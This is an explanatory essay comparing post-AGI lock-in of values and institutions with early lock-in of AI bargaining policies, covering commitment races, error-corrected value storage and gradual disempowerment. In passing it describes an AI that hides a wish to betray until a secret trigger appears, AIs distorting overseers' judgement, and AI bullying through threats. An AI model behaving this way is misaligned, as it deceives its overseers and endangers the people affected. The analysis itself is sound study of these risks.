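# Early lock-in of AI bargaining policies compared with lock-in of values and institutions

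## What each argument says will become fixed

In writing about advanced AI, lock-in means that some feature of the future becomes fixed. The discussion usually starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Two arguments hold that choices made around the arrival of AGI could become very hard to undo. The first is that whoever holds power at that point might be able to fix the world's values and institutions for a very long time. The second is that AI systems might settle into ways of bargaining, including how they make demands and threats and a readiness to fight, well before the disputes in which those ways matter. Published work seldom compares the two arguments in full, so much of any comparison is inference.

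The philosopher William MacAskill gives an example of institutional lock-in in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Suppose that after AGI, one country, company or alliance has military power that nobody can contest, and it wants its constitution to last forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It lets that AGI run the country, or it builds every military and police robot to obey the constitution and refer unclear cases to the AGI. It keeps copies of the AGI in many places and can reload the original to check whether later versions have drifted. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. The AGI doesn't age or die, so the constitution could stay in force indefinitely.

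The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on worst-case risks from advanced AI, presents the bargaining case in its April 2026 agenda. Two AIs dispute a resource. Each can lock a successor (a later AI system that it designs or trains) into demanding 60% of the resource, and each needs some time to verify what the other has done. If both act within that time, their successors together demand 120% of the resource, and neither can back down. If the result is a war that destroys most of the resource, either AI would have done better by accepting 40%.

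### Lock-in of values and institutions

*AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the definition of lock-in that MacAskill calls the best he knows. A feature of humanity's long-term future locks in at a particular time if there is notable uncertainty before that time about how it will turn out and much less afterwards, meaning that a much smaller set of outcomes still has a non-trivial probability. The probabilities are those an observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours, while still treating the weather and the exact DNA of future people as random. Human extinction is a lock-in event on this definition, and so is a scattering of independent groups into space if it makes global coordination permanently infeasible.

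They then define global value lock-in. Before it happens, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values. Afterwards, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller subset of those values, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values from outside it. The lock-in must last for at least millions of years and make a substantial difference to how valuable the future is, but it need not last until the end of civilisation. For example, a lock-in that lasts a billion years and ends when our descendants meet aliens would still count.

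Institutional lock-in is the same idea applied to an arrangement of power, such as a constitution, a regime or a treaty. It often accompanies value lock-in but can occur without it. For example, an institution that guarantees democratic votes for a million years is locked in, even though the voters' values can keep changing. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe such an institution as stable against everything except certain people's decisions, and they think building one could plausibly be good. MacAskill cares much more about whether values persist than about whether any particular regime does, and he includes values that specify how they should themselves be revised.

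An earlier definition, from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), describes lock-in as the point at which key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, notes in its survey of definitions that Ord's larger project was to sort existential catastrophes. One of his categories is the unrecoverable dystopia, so it was natural to ask whether people could still get out. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject this test because it depends on deciding who is able to make a change. For example, the AGI that enforces the constitution may well have the power to rewrite it, but it never will, because its makers designed it not to want to. Ord's wording leaves unclear whether that constitution is possible to change, while their definition, which is based on probability, gives a clear answer. They concede that their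 definition doesn't distinguish a ruler who rashly fixes his current best guess from a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it remains willing to.

MacAskill goes further and prefers to drop "lock-in" as the central term. He is arguing against the view that the effects of our actions fade over long periods, so that preventing extinction is the only reliable way to influence the far future. To answer it, he needs effects that could easily not have occurred, are expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably change how good the future is. He calls this persistent path-dependence. He thinks "lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can escape, which leaves out rulers who could change course but don't. Defining it as a state that persists would leave out a society that settles into an endless cycle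 of boom and bust. His other example is whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world after superintelligence, which could matter enormously even if the dominant country's government later changed beyond recognition.

This is mostly a disagreement about labels. MacAskill grants that lock-in, under the 2023 definition, is just a large amount of predictable path-dependence, with no sharp line where "notable" uncertainty begins. The probability definition is more useful for comparing values with bargaining because it doesn't require anyone to be trapped or anything to stay the same.

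The definition of lock-in has also become broader over time. Formation Research traces part of the idea to Nick Bostrom's notion of a singleton (2005), a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Riedel still defined lock-in in 2021 through an AGI singleton whose values don't change, but the 2023 definition doesn't require a singleton. More recently, the argument has turned to timing. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) questions the widely held view that long-lasting agreements should wait until people have reflected at length. It argues that some mutually beneficial deals are possible only while both sides are unsure how things will turn out.

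### Bargaining and commitment

"Bargaining" in this literature covers much more than negotiating a price. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling included tacit bargaining, in which adversaries watch and interpret each other's behaviour without exchanging offers. His examples include wage negotiations, the threat of massive retaliation and taking the right of way from a taxi. He was interested in the part of bargaining where more for one side means less for the other, as when two dynamite trucks meet on a road wide enough for one. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) applies this to AI, in disputes that include litigation, diplomacy between national AGI projects, the division of computing power and the rules for settling space.

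A bargaining policy is an agent's rule for deciding what to demand, what to accept and what to do if there is no agreement. It can be as crude as "demand 60% and fight otherwise", or it can depend on the other side. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, an agent demands everything if it can prove that its counterpart would eventually give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half.

A bargainer might want to fix such a rule in advance because, as Schelling argued, the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller, who knows this, can hold out for nearly all of it. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any price above $16,000 would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him.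 If the seller can see the bet, the seller's best remaining option is to sell for $16,000. The bet is a credible commitment, a restriction on one's own future conduct that others can verify and expect to hold.

Bargainers risk committing to incompatible demands as soon as communication is delayed. Schelling imagined two people who bargain by letter, where an offer binds the sender on signature but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. If the buyer signs at $16,000 while the seller is signing at $19,000, there is no sale, although many prices would have suited both. Apart from the stakes and the technology, this is the same as the case of the two AIs that each demand 60%. Schelling also described a counterpart to the successor, a bargaining agent whose instructions are difficult or impossible to change.

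The application to AI came much later. Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) dated discussion of the issue back to 2009 and described agents that hurry to commit before they have thought enough, because whoever commits earlier can shape what the others do. In his example, two AGIs modify themselves early on to punish bullies. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution would give (the division that maximises the product of both sides' gains). The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. Both are respectable standards of fairness, but they can recommend different divisions. When the two AGIs meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war. Kokotajlo added that he didn't regard this as the default outcome. Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial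 Intelligence* (2020) turned the subject into a research programme, arguing that AI could change how well agents can commit, modify themselves or create successors, and model one another.

All of this requires a multipolar world, in which several actors hold power and none can dictate to the rest. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021), Torges argued that AI systems in such a world might fail to reach a deal, even if each one does what its developers want, and all end up much worse off than under a negotiated agreement. Torges compared this to the Cuban Missile Crisis, when both governments came close to total nuclear war even though they would have considered it a moral catastrophe.

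The bargaining claim rests mainly on Torges's argument that by the time later, cleverer AI systems could take on the problem, "development may have already locked in priors or strong preferences over bargaining solutions". Priors here are an agent's starting beliefs about others, such as how often a threat is a bluff. If one system believes its own threat is credible and its counterpart believes it is a bluff, a dispute can escalate even though neither has made a logical error. Torges thought that these priors and preferences might become fixed by accident or on purpose, and claimed only that later systems are not guaranteed to be able to solve the problem.

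Bargaining lock-in is the fixing of a bargaining policy, or of the traits that generate it, before the dispute in which the agent uses it. This use of the term is somewhat broader than the 2023 definition of lock-in, because the outcome of the dispute, rather than the policy itself, narrows the long-run future. The policy is a feature of an agent and may have no effect if no dispute occurs.

Researchers on AI conflict most want to prevent what they call unendorsed conflict, which results from a series of decisions by AI systems that none of the human principals would endorse on reflection. The principals are the people on whose behalf the systems act. The definition excludes wars that people would order their AIs to start even after reflection, because human motives cause those wars. It can include a war that an overseer approved at the time, if the AI had already distorted the overseer's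 judgement. What counts as adequate reflection is vague, but some cases are clear, since hardly anyone would, on reflection, endorse a war that began because two messages crossed in transit.

### What could harden

It helps to separate three things that writers on bargaining lock-in sometimes run together.

The most obvious way a bargaining policy can become fixed is through an explicit commitment, when an AI or its overseers decide to bind its future conduct, as in the 60% case. DiGiovanni uses "commitment" broadly, so that an agent also commits itself when it changes its own values, adopts a particular theory of rational decision or hands over to a successor. Each of these involves a decision that somebody could have advised against.

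Training can produce a disposition without any such decision. If developers train several systems in a shared environment and keep whichever scores highest, a system gains by lowering its rivals' scores as well as by raising its own. Such training may produce spite, a preference for others doing badly. Norms of fairness could also arise unplanned. Torges suggests that an AI might come to refuse offers it regards as unfair because training rewarded refusal, or because it learned to imitate people who refuse such offers. Two labs working independently could easily produce AIs with different norms, and even a network's random starting weights might make a difference.

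The third possibility is an architecture that can't make cooperative commitments. The system may not want to fight, but its design gives it no way to make or verify the promise that would avoid a fight. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a sensible safety rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs wiped out humanity, the surviving AI might want to adopt a surrogate goal, a new goal added so that others threaten that goal instead of what its designers cared about. Nobody would be left to give permission. In trying to prevent misalignment, the developers would have unknowingly blocked a way of limiting the damage from threats.

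These overlap. For example, a norm of refusing unfair offers works much like a commitment, whatever its origin. But a developer who checks only for explicit commitments would miss spite. Training out spite may still leave a system that nobody else can trust.

Anyone who argues that values and institutions, or bargaining policies, will be locked in must explain what fixes them, what keeps them fixed once someone has a reason to change them, how long they must last, and what harm follows. The cause might be a ruler's decision or a training run that nobody thought of as a decision. An AGI that enforces a constitution can resist its opponents, whereas an AI stuck with a bad bargaining policy may itself prefer a different one. Value lock-in must last millions of years to count, while a demand for 60% need only last until the other side has made its own demand and the fighting has started. Fixed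 values do harm if they are bad, but some, such as basic human rights, might be worth fixing. Some fixed bargaining policies can also be useful, such as a commitment to cooperate with anyone who has made the same commitment. A fixed bargaining policy does harm when it meets an incompatible one, which can happen even if both sides have decent values.

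## How values and institutions could be held in place

MacAskill's example of an AGI that enforces a constitution forever draws on a longer argument in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, where Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman ask whether an institution with AGI could keep its values fixed for millions of years. It would have to store those values without losing detail, build AI systems that pursue them, keep the systems from drifting away from them, and withstand attempts to end it. They claim that this is feasible but say little about how likely anyone is to do it.

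### Storing the values

Writing preserves values badly. The people who wrote the Bible recorded too little of what they believed for anyone today to find out what they would have thought about a moral problem that new technology creates. An institution with AGI could preserve a whole mind and question it. If whole-brain emulation (a working copy of a human brain on a computer) becomes possible, the mind could be a founder's. If not, the institution could design an AI that discusses difficult cases with the founders until it can judge new ones as they would. Either method could preserve a narrow value, such as a ban on certain weapons, or an open-ended one, such as doing whatever a particular group of people would have wanted.

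Computers make errors, but they can also correct them, most simply by storing several copies of each bit and using the majority value. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted, independently of the others. With three copies, the majority is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. With five, it is wrong about once in 100,000. Each further pair of copies cuts the chance of error roughly thirtyfold, so the error rate falls exponentially while storage grows only linearly. More efficient codes need even less storage. For long messages, they can make the chance of error arbitrarily small with only a constant factor of extra storage.

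Computation is harder to protect, because an error in one step can spoil every later step. One solution is to break the computation into parts, run each part on several machines and pass on the most common output. A computation with *w* operations has *w* chances to go wrong, so each operation must become more reliable as *w* grows. Reliability improves exponentially with extra hardware, so the hardware for each operation needs to grow only in proportion to log *w*. The corrected computation therefore takes about *w* log *w* operations. For example, going from a billion operations to a billion billion only doubles the overhead on each one.

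These methods work only on discrete numbers, which almost all AI systems already use, and only if errors are independent. A meteor that hits a computer damages every bit at once, and no code can recover the data from that machine. The institution would therefore keep copies in many places, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy them all.

### Preventing drift

The institution also needs AI systems that act on the stored values. Designers can't yet reliably give an AI the goals they intend, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that this problem could be very hard. They argue that lock-in needs only an easier version of it. Human-level AI is enough, so the institution doesn't have to control anything much cleverer than its own testers. It can use slow and expensive methods, because a dominant institution can forbid faster rivals. The AI's values can also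 differ somewhat from the founders'. For example, an AI that guards against weapons of mass destruction can judge borderline cases differently from its makers, as long as it stops the flagrant ones. If even this version proves too hard, they expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling the world, so failure wouldn't leave humans free to shape the future.

An AI that starts out with the right goals could still lose them. Error correction protects a program from corruption, but it can't prevent changes that come from the program running correctly. An AI that acts in the world has to keep learning, and learning could shift its goals if they are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be. Goals also depend on concepts, which can change. An AI that aims to preserve democracy might come to understand "vote" differently after a century of new technology.

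An institution can correct drift by going back to the original AI, as in MacAskill's example. When a hard question comes up, it can start a fresh copy, tell it the facts and ask for a judgement. The presentation might sway the answer, so the institution can start many copies, give each the evidence in a different order and let them compare conclusions. A majority vote then removes drift that is effectively random. Some jobs, such as research, take too long for frequent resets. In those cases, copies that have spent much less time on the subject could supervise the researcher and approve each new design. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a cruder method, in which a regime takes a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and continually replaces its AI workforce with fresh copies.

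Voting among minds, like voting among bits, can't correct an error that every copy shares. If one argument would change the mind of every copy that hears it, the vote will be unanimous even though their values have drifted. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that the institution could train weak AIs to recognise such an argument and keep everyone else away from it. It could also ban philosophy, or stop technological progress so that no new dilemmas arise. Even an incoherent set of values could last that way. But their conclusion is narrower if careful reflection tends to lead everyone to similar values, because only institutions that refuse to reflect could then lock in a wide variety of them.

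Testing could also miss an AI that wanted to betray the institution but waited for a signal that it can recognise and its testers can't produce, such as the factors of a certain very large number. The institution would then have to rely on supervision, or on tools for reading the AI's internal computations, and it is uncertain how well such tools will work. Resetting and interrogating minds that may be able to suffer is a serious moral problem, though that wouldn't stop an unscrupulous ruler.

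### Preventing disruption

The last step assumes a dominant institution, one with uncontested military and economic power. Natural disasters pose little threat to it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use Toby Ord's estimate that the risk of a natural disaster causing human extinction or permanent collapse is about 1 in 10,000 this century. At a constant rate, that adds up to about a 63% chance over a million years, so their argument depends on AI being hardier than people. They have good reasons to think it would be. Disease wouldn't affect an AI civilisation. The worst asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions kill mainly by filling the sky with dust, which ruins harvests, and an AI civilisation could run on nuclear power until the dust settled.

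The remaining threat is deliberate opposition. If AI systems do all the work that the institution depends on, people can't threaten it by striking or refusing orders. They would have to attack it, and the institution could assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting computing power similar to or greater than a human brain's cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year, and watching everyone would cost several times the world's annual economic output. Universal surveillance therefore depends on much cheaper computing and a much richer world. Both are plausible after AGI, and the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade.

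Less surveillance would probably be enough, because the institution mainly has to stop others from building weapons that could rival or destroy it, and from leaving for parts of space that it doesn't control. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's main doubt here is about cybersecurity, since a single hack might do worldwide damage when power is so centralised. The institution wouldn't have to be a tyranny, since it could still let people change its policies by voting.

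They consider the arguments about storage and disruption solid. They are less sure about alignment and drift, where they know of no credible objection to total stability but can't rule out every possible source of change. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could achieve that by stagnating completely. To last for trillions of years, it would have to travel through space, where it might meet aliens. Leaving aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%.

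This weighting seems right, but the steps are less separate than they appear in the list. The surest way to prevent drift is to stop the world from changing, and only an institution that already dominates the world can do that. A country with rivals has to keep learning and improving its AI to avoid falling behind, and its AI's values are most likely to shift during that process.

### MacAskill's further mechanisms

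MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* adds ways values could last without an AGI guarding a constitution. The simplest is that the people in power don't die. If Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s, or trained an AI to imitate him closely, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine that stopped ageing could have a similar effect.

Even rulers who die could choose the values of later generations. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs, whose preferences their designers can choose, and parents might eventually choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could then create subjects who sincerely love the regime and wouldn't need to watch them, which would remove the most expensive part of the dominant institution. The same technology could entrench values without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that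 science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress works the same way, it could end once each generation can make the next share its values.

People might also lock in their own values. A religious believer could choose to become so certain of the faith that no evidence could shake it. Someone could also choose to want to obey a particular teacher and to want to keep that preference, which would give them a reason not to change it later. MacAskill thinks the pressure to do this could spread well beyond extremists, because people might have to prove their loyalty to whatever their community considers decent.

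Other developments would remove threats that have toppled rulers in the past. One is technological maturity, the point at which people have invented essentially everything there is to invent. After that, no new weapon or means of communication could disturb the existing order. Another is lasting defence-dominance, in which holding territory stays much easier than conquering it. Castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage, because someone eventually invented a way past them. At technological maturity there would be no more such inventions, so defenders who had the advantage then would keep it.

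Defence-dominance could hold values and institutions in place without a single ruler. If star systems are easy to defend and whoever reaches one first gets to keep it, the groups that are strongest when space settlement begins could own almost everything indefinitely. The world would then be locked in but still multipolar. Auctioning star systems would favour whoever was richest at the time. Lock-in could happen early, since sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way at close to the speed of light would probably take only minutes or hours of the sun's energy output.

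MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, or how widely the possible futures differ in value, will fall by about a third this century. Someone who knew everything that had happened by 2100 would, on average, be left with two-thirds of the variance we face today. He attributes most of the fall to events other than human extinction or AI takeover, so these other events account for more than a sixth of today's variance. That is a large claim about one century in a future that might last for billions of years. The estimate is a personal judgement rather than a calculation from the individual mechanisms.

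### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill thinks lock-in is more likely than it first appears because nobody has to achieve it all at once. Suppose the leaders of a world government can secure their power for only ten years. They could use that time to make it very likely that they stay in power for another twenty, and then use those twenty years to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A group might also lock in more over time, at first only making sure that it stays in power and later locking in particular laws.

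Suppose the leaders have a 10% chance of losing control in the first period, and the risk halves in each period after that. Their chance of keeping control forever is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, which comes to about 0.81. If the risk instead stays at 10%, they have a 35% chance of keeping control for ten periods and about a 0.5% chance for fifty, and they are certain to lose it eventually. To have any chance of keeping control forever, they need the risk to fall fast enough that the sum of the risks over all periods is finite. If the risk is 10% in the first period, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the sum is infinite and they are still certain to lose control eventually, though they would have about a 24% chance of keeping it for a million periods.

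Lock-in doesn't have to last forever, though. In MacAskill's example, each period is twice as long as the last, so 18 periods cover about 2.6 million years. Even with a constant risk of 10% per period, the leaders would have a 15% chance of lasting that long, which is enough to count as lock-in under the 2023 definition. The result depends on whether the leaders can keep making their position safer. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give a reason to think they can, since knowledge of how to build stable AI would accumulate. A rival with equally good AI could undo that advantage.

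They also explain why leaders might begin this process without any ambition to rule forever. AGI could speed up technology and politics so much that one year would bring as many wars and shifts of power as decades do now. Leaders who only wanted to live out their natural lives safely would then need a far more stable society than any today. Once they had built one, making it last much longer might take little extra effort.

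Society needs to enter a permanent state only once for lock-in to occur, so repeated failures wouldn't show that it is impossible. If there were a 0.1% chance of entering such a state each year, the chance would be 63% over a thousand years and more than 99% over five thousand. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman regard this as a solid reason to expect some features of society to stabilise eventually. The argument assumes that truly permanent states exist and that the yearly chance doesn't shrink towards zero.

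MacAskill thinks the point of no return could come before anyone has the technology for permanent control, and may already have come. The US Founding Fathers wrote liberal values into the Constitution, and those values have survived in recognisable form for more than two centuries. If the United States develops superintelligence first and builds AGI-enforced institutions on the same ideals, the founders will have influenced the very distant future without knowing they could.

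### Increasing returns

Economists have also studied how lock-in can happen without anyone wanting it. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. At first they choose at random. When one side gets ahead by chance, perhaps because a dog runs into the road, it becomes safer to join the majority, and soon everyone drives on that side. The winning side needn't be the better one, and persuading a few drivers to switch wouldn't change the outcome.

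The general idea is increasing returns, meaning that an option becomes more valuable as more people choose it. In Arthur's main model, two technologies compete for buyers who arrive in random order. Half prefer A and half prefer B. Suppose buyers get 10 extra units of benefit from their favourite, plus 1 unit for each person who already uses whichever technology they pick. While the race is close, everyone chooses their favourite, so A's lead goes up or down by one at random with each buyer. But once A leads by 11, even those who prefer B do better with A, so everyone chooses A from then on. With these numbers, one technology or the other locks in after 121 buyers on average. If popularity made each technology less valuable, the leader would lose buyers and the two would share the market.

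Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, added that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily change the outcome, and that people's expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, gives the real example of railways, where a track gauge is more valuable to a railway when more of its connecting lines use it.

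The economic historian Paul David extended the idea from technologies to institutions in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (1994). He argued that shared experience gives people consistent expectations, which let them coordinate without anyone in charge. He also compared an organisation's communication channels and codes to long-lived machinery. An organisation that has built everything around one set of codes can't easily replace them. Similarly, Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that early choices about training data and safety rules may leave "foundational imprints", which developers could pass on to successor AI systems.

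The best-known objection comes from the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who think this literature conflates claims of very different strength. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they distinguish three degrees of path dependence and illustrate them with VHS and Beta, two rival home video formats. If the formats were equally good and VHS won by luck, the path dependence is first-degree and did no harm. If Beta later turned out to be better but nobody could have known at the time, the path dependence is second-degree, and the choice was regrettable but not a mistake. Only the third degree involves an error that people could have avoided or could still fix, for example if most buyers preferred Beta all along but didn't know that others did too.

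They argue that the third degree is rare, because people who lose from a bad standard have a reason to organise a switch. They also dispute the most famous example, David's account of the QWERTY keyboard. David repeated a claim that typists who switched to the rival Dvorak layout would recover the cost of retraining within ten days. If so, it is strange that employers didn't pay for the training.

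This is a strong objection to the view that markets often get stuck with bad products, but a weaker one to the claim that values and institutions could be locked in. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that history constrains later choices, and they list language, customs and laws among the things people inherit. They ask whether the result is inefficient, judged by what people want. If values themselves become fixed, people may be content with the result and not want to switch. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) also limited their conclusion to private markets, where they found no empirical support for lock-in to inferior outcomes, and wrote that less is known outside markets.

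The more serious limitation is that increasing returns hold a standard in place only while people gain from using the same one, and a government can override them. In Britain, the Gauge Act of 1846 settled the dispute over railway gauges. In the United States, as Jedlička recounts, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty incompatible ones. Increasing returns could therefore explain how an accident early in AI development becomes entrenched for decades, but something else would have to preserve it for millions of years.

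### Gradual disempowerment

Lock-in could also happen without anyone planning it if economies and governments stopped needing people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this need, more than voting or any other deliberate control, keeps large institutions roughly in line with human interests. About 60% of US national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Governments depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve human interests.

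Oil-rich states provide a partial precedent. A government that lives on oil revenue instead of taxes on its citizens can be less responsive to them, and a government that lives on taxes from AI companies might do the same. With an automated army, a government would also no longer risk soldiers refusing to fire on a crowd. This could happen without any AI plotting against anyone, because companies that insist on human decisions lose out to those that don't, and countries face the same pressure.

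People would presumably notice that they were losing influence and try to stop it, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that their attempts could backfire. If the state taxes AI profits and gives the money to citizens who no longer have jobs, those citizens depend on a state that no longer needs them. Companies that profit from AI can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. People might remain rich for a long time and still lose all influence over where society is heading. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become effectively irreversible, because strikes, elections and revolts work only when people can withdraw something the system needs.

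Jedlička finds this implausible as a forecast because the feedback in the scenario only ever makes matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Workers have resisted new technology before. The Luddites broke textile machinery in the 1810s, and film and television writers have recently gone on strike over AI. The workers now under threat are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. Jedlička also expects the United States, the European Union and China to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single global outcome less likely.

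Resistance is most effective while employers and governments still need people, so Jedlička's examples show that people can contest the early stages, but not that they could recover their influence after losing it. Different national rules might not help much if countries that keep humans in charge fall behind those that don't. But Kulveit and colleagues haven't shown that the process would reach the point of no return before a backlash stopped it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets the appropriate standard, by which disempowerment is permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. Evidence that human influence is declining establishes only the first condition.

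Gradual disempowerment also needn't lock in values. It would settle that humans no longer hold power, but the AI systems and institutions left in charge might keep competing and changing for a very long time, so their values could remain as unpredictable as ever.

### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson objected to the whole idea in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, about MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Hanson thinks the book confuses two processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and forbids any deviation. In the other, nobody takes over, but competition among many groups eventually makes the fittest values the most common. MacAskill's most dramatic predictions concern the takeover, and Hanson doesn't think immortality would be enough to bring one about.

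Immortality doesn't produce a takeover, because immortal beings can compete with one another indefinitely. Hanson notes that people thought until recently that individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete. Immortality doesn't produce stable values either. Firms, clubs, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. Software also doesn't die, but it changes and "consistently rots". Hanson doubts that AGI will keep its values in a separate module that learning can't change. The only scenario he considers even remotely adequate is "foom", in which a single AI improves so quickly that it overpowers everyone else, and he has long been sceptical of that. Even then, the victor would meet aliens in roughly a billion years, so its values wouldn't last forever.

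Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman first posted their argument in October 2022, after Hanson's objection, and it answers several of these points. They agree that AGI might not keep its goals separate from its beliefs, which is why they rely on resets, supervision and votes. They think firms and nations are a poor guide because they have to work through people who have their own aims and eventually leave or die. They don't dispute Hanson's point about aliens, but a lock-in that lasts a billion years easily meets their definition.

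The point about software is harder to dismiss. Old programs often stop working because the systems around them have changed, even when their code is intact. An AI that the institution keeps resetting could become useless in the same way. To prevent this, the institution must either let the AI learn, which risks drift, or stop the world from changing, which requires dominance. Hanson's doubts about takeover therefore also weaken the argument for stable values.

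Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman don't rely on foom to explain how such an institution could become dominant. They say that most of the world's economic and military powers could agree to set it up, and that it could start out only moderately stable. That shows lock-in is possible without foom, but not that it is likely. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a reason to expect one country or company to pull ahead. If two economies follow the same exponential path and one is slightly further along, the ratio of their sizes stays constant. If the growth rate keeps rising, that ratio increases. In their toy example, the leader's economy is about 20 times the size of the follower's at one point and about 150 times at the next. This is less extreme than foom, because a whole economy does the growing, but someone who doubts foom will probably doubt this too. Defence-dominance doesn't require anyone to pull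 ahead, since it could freeze a division of power among many groups.

Hanson also objects to the remedy in MacAskill's book, which proposed a long period of reflection before any irreversible choice, along with rules to stop one country or culture from overwhelming the rest. He argues that a central authority strong enough to enforce this would itself be the most likely source of lock-in. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such an authority than under open competition, and suspects that many people favour regulation because they want to protect their current values from rivals that might win.

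MacAskill partly anticipated this in describing a "lock-in paradox", in which people have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman likewise accept that an institution open to change only through voting or moral reflection might need some of the same mechanisms as one that fixes particular values, though they hope it can leave out those that block progress. But anyone who builds these mechanisms has to trust whoever controls them later, and Hanson's worry applies most strongly to a world government created to keep the future open.

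## How a bargaining policy could be fixed before the dispute

A bargaining policy can become fixed without a dominant institution to protect it. An AI might bind itself because it expects a better deal from doing so, or training might leave it with habits that nobody chose. Researchers have developed the argument about deliberate commitment in more detail, starting from the idea that bargainers might race to commit first.

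### Commitment races

*The Commitment Races problem* is about agents that choose whatever action has the best expected consequences and don't care how the situation came about. Kokotajlo calls such agents bullies, because they will threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they worry enough about their reputation. When two of them meet, whichever commits earlier can largely dictate what the other does. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other must swerve or crash, but if both do this at once, they crash.

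"Earlier" here refers to the order in which agents learn about each other, not to clock time, because an agent gives in only to commitments it knows about when it chooses. If one AI commits on Monday and another commits on Friday without knowing about the first commitment, the first AI gains nothing by acting sooner. An agent can therefore protect itself from a rival's commitment by not knowing about it.

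Both agents would do better if they learned more before committing. But each can gain by committing while the other is still thinking, so both may commit too soon. Kokotajlo gives this answer to the objection that no AGI would be stupid enough to make a commitment with obviously bad results. An AGI may commit before it is as wise as it will become, and make mistakes that nobody has foreseen. Another objection is that an AI persuaded by this argument for committing early would also accept many other bad arguments for haste, and so would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes so but wouldn't count on it.

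Brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, partly because people find it hard to commit themselves in advance. As a toddler, one of Kokotajlo's friends used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but she couldn't commit herself to doing it. An AI that can alter its own code might be able to make that kind of commitment. Reputation also restrains people, since a child who hands over lunch money to a bully can expect more bullying later. Kokotajlo thinks reputation may restrain an AGI less, partly because a single threat could be so much more devastating.

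This still doesn't explain why an AI that can rewrite its own code would make such a rigid commitment. It could instead promise to demand 60% unless that would start a war. We need a model that allows flexible promises to see whether they solve the problem.

### The two-phase model

DiGiovanni starts from a branch of game theory in which players choose computer programs that can respond to each other's code. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, dispute a resource, such as the contents of a document that sets out how a jointly trained successor should behave. Each AI will eventually commit to a program, which is its procedure for deciding how to bargain. The program can take into account the other side's program and other facts, such as whether third parties are watching. Time T is the first moment when each AI knows which program the other has committed to.

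After T, each AI credibly reports what it demands and what it will do if they fail to agree, such as leaving the resource alone or starting a war. Bargaining ends when they agree on compatible demands and divide the resource, or when they lock in incompatible demands and each does what it said it would. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives an example in which two AIs negotiate over a successor's values. One AI's program demands a 50% share no matter what. The other's demands 80% and triggers a doomsday device if the first AI refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so the first AI refuses and the device goes off.

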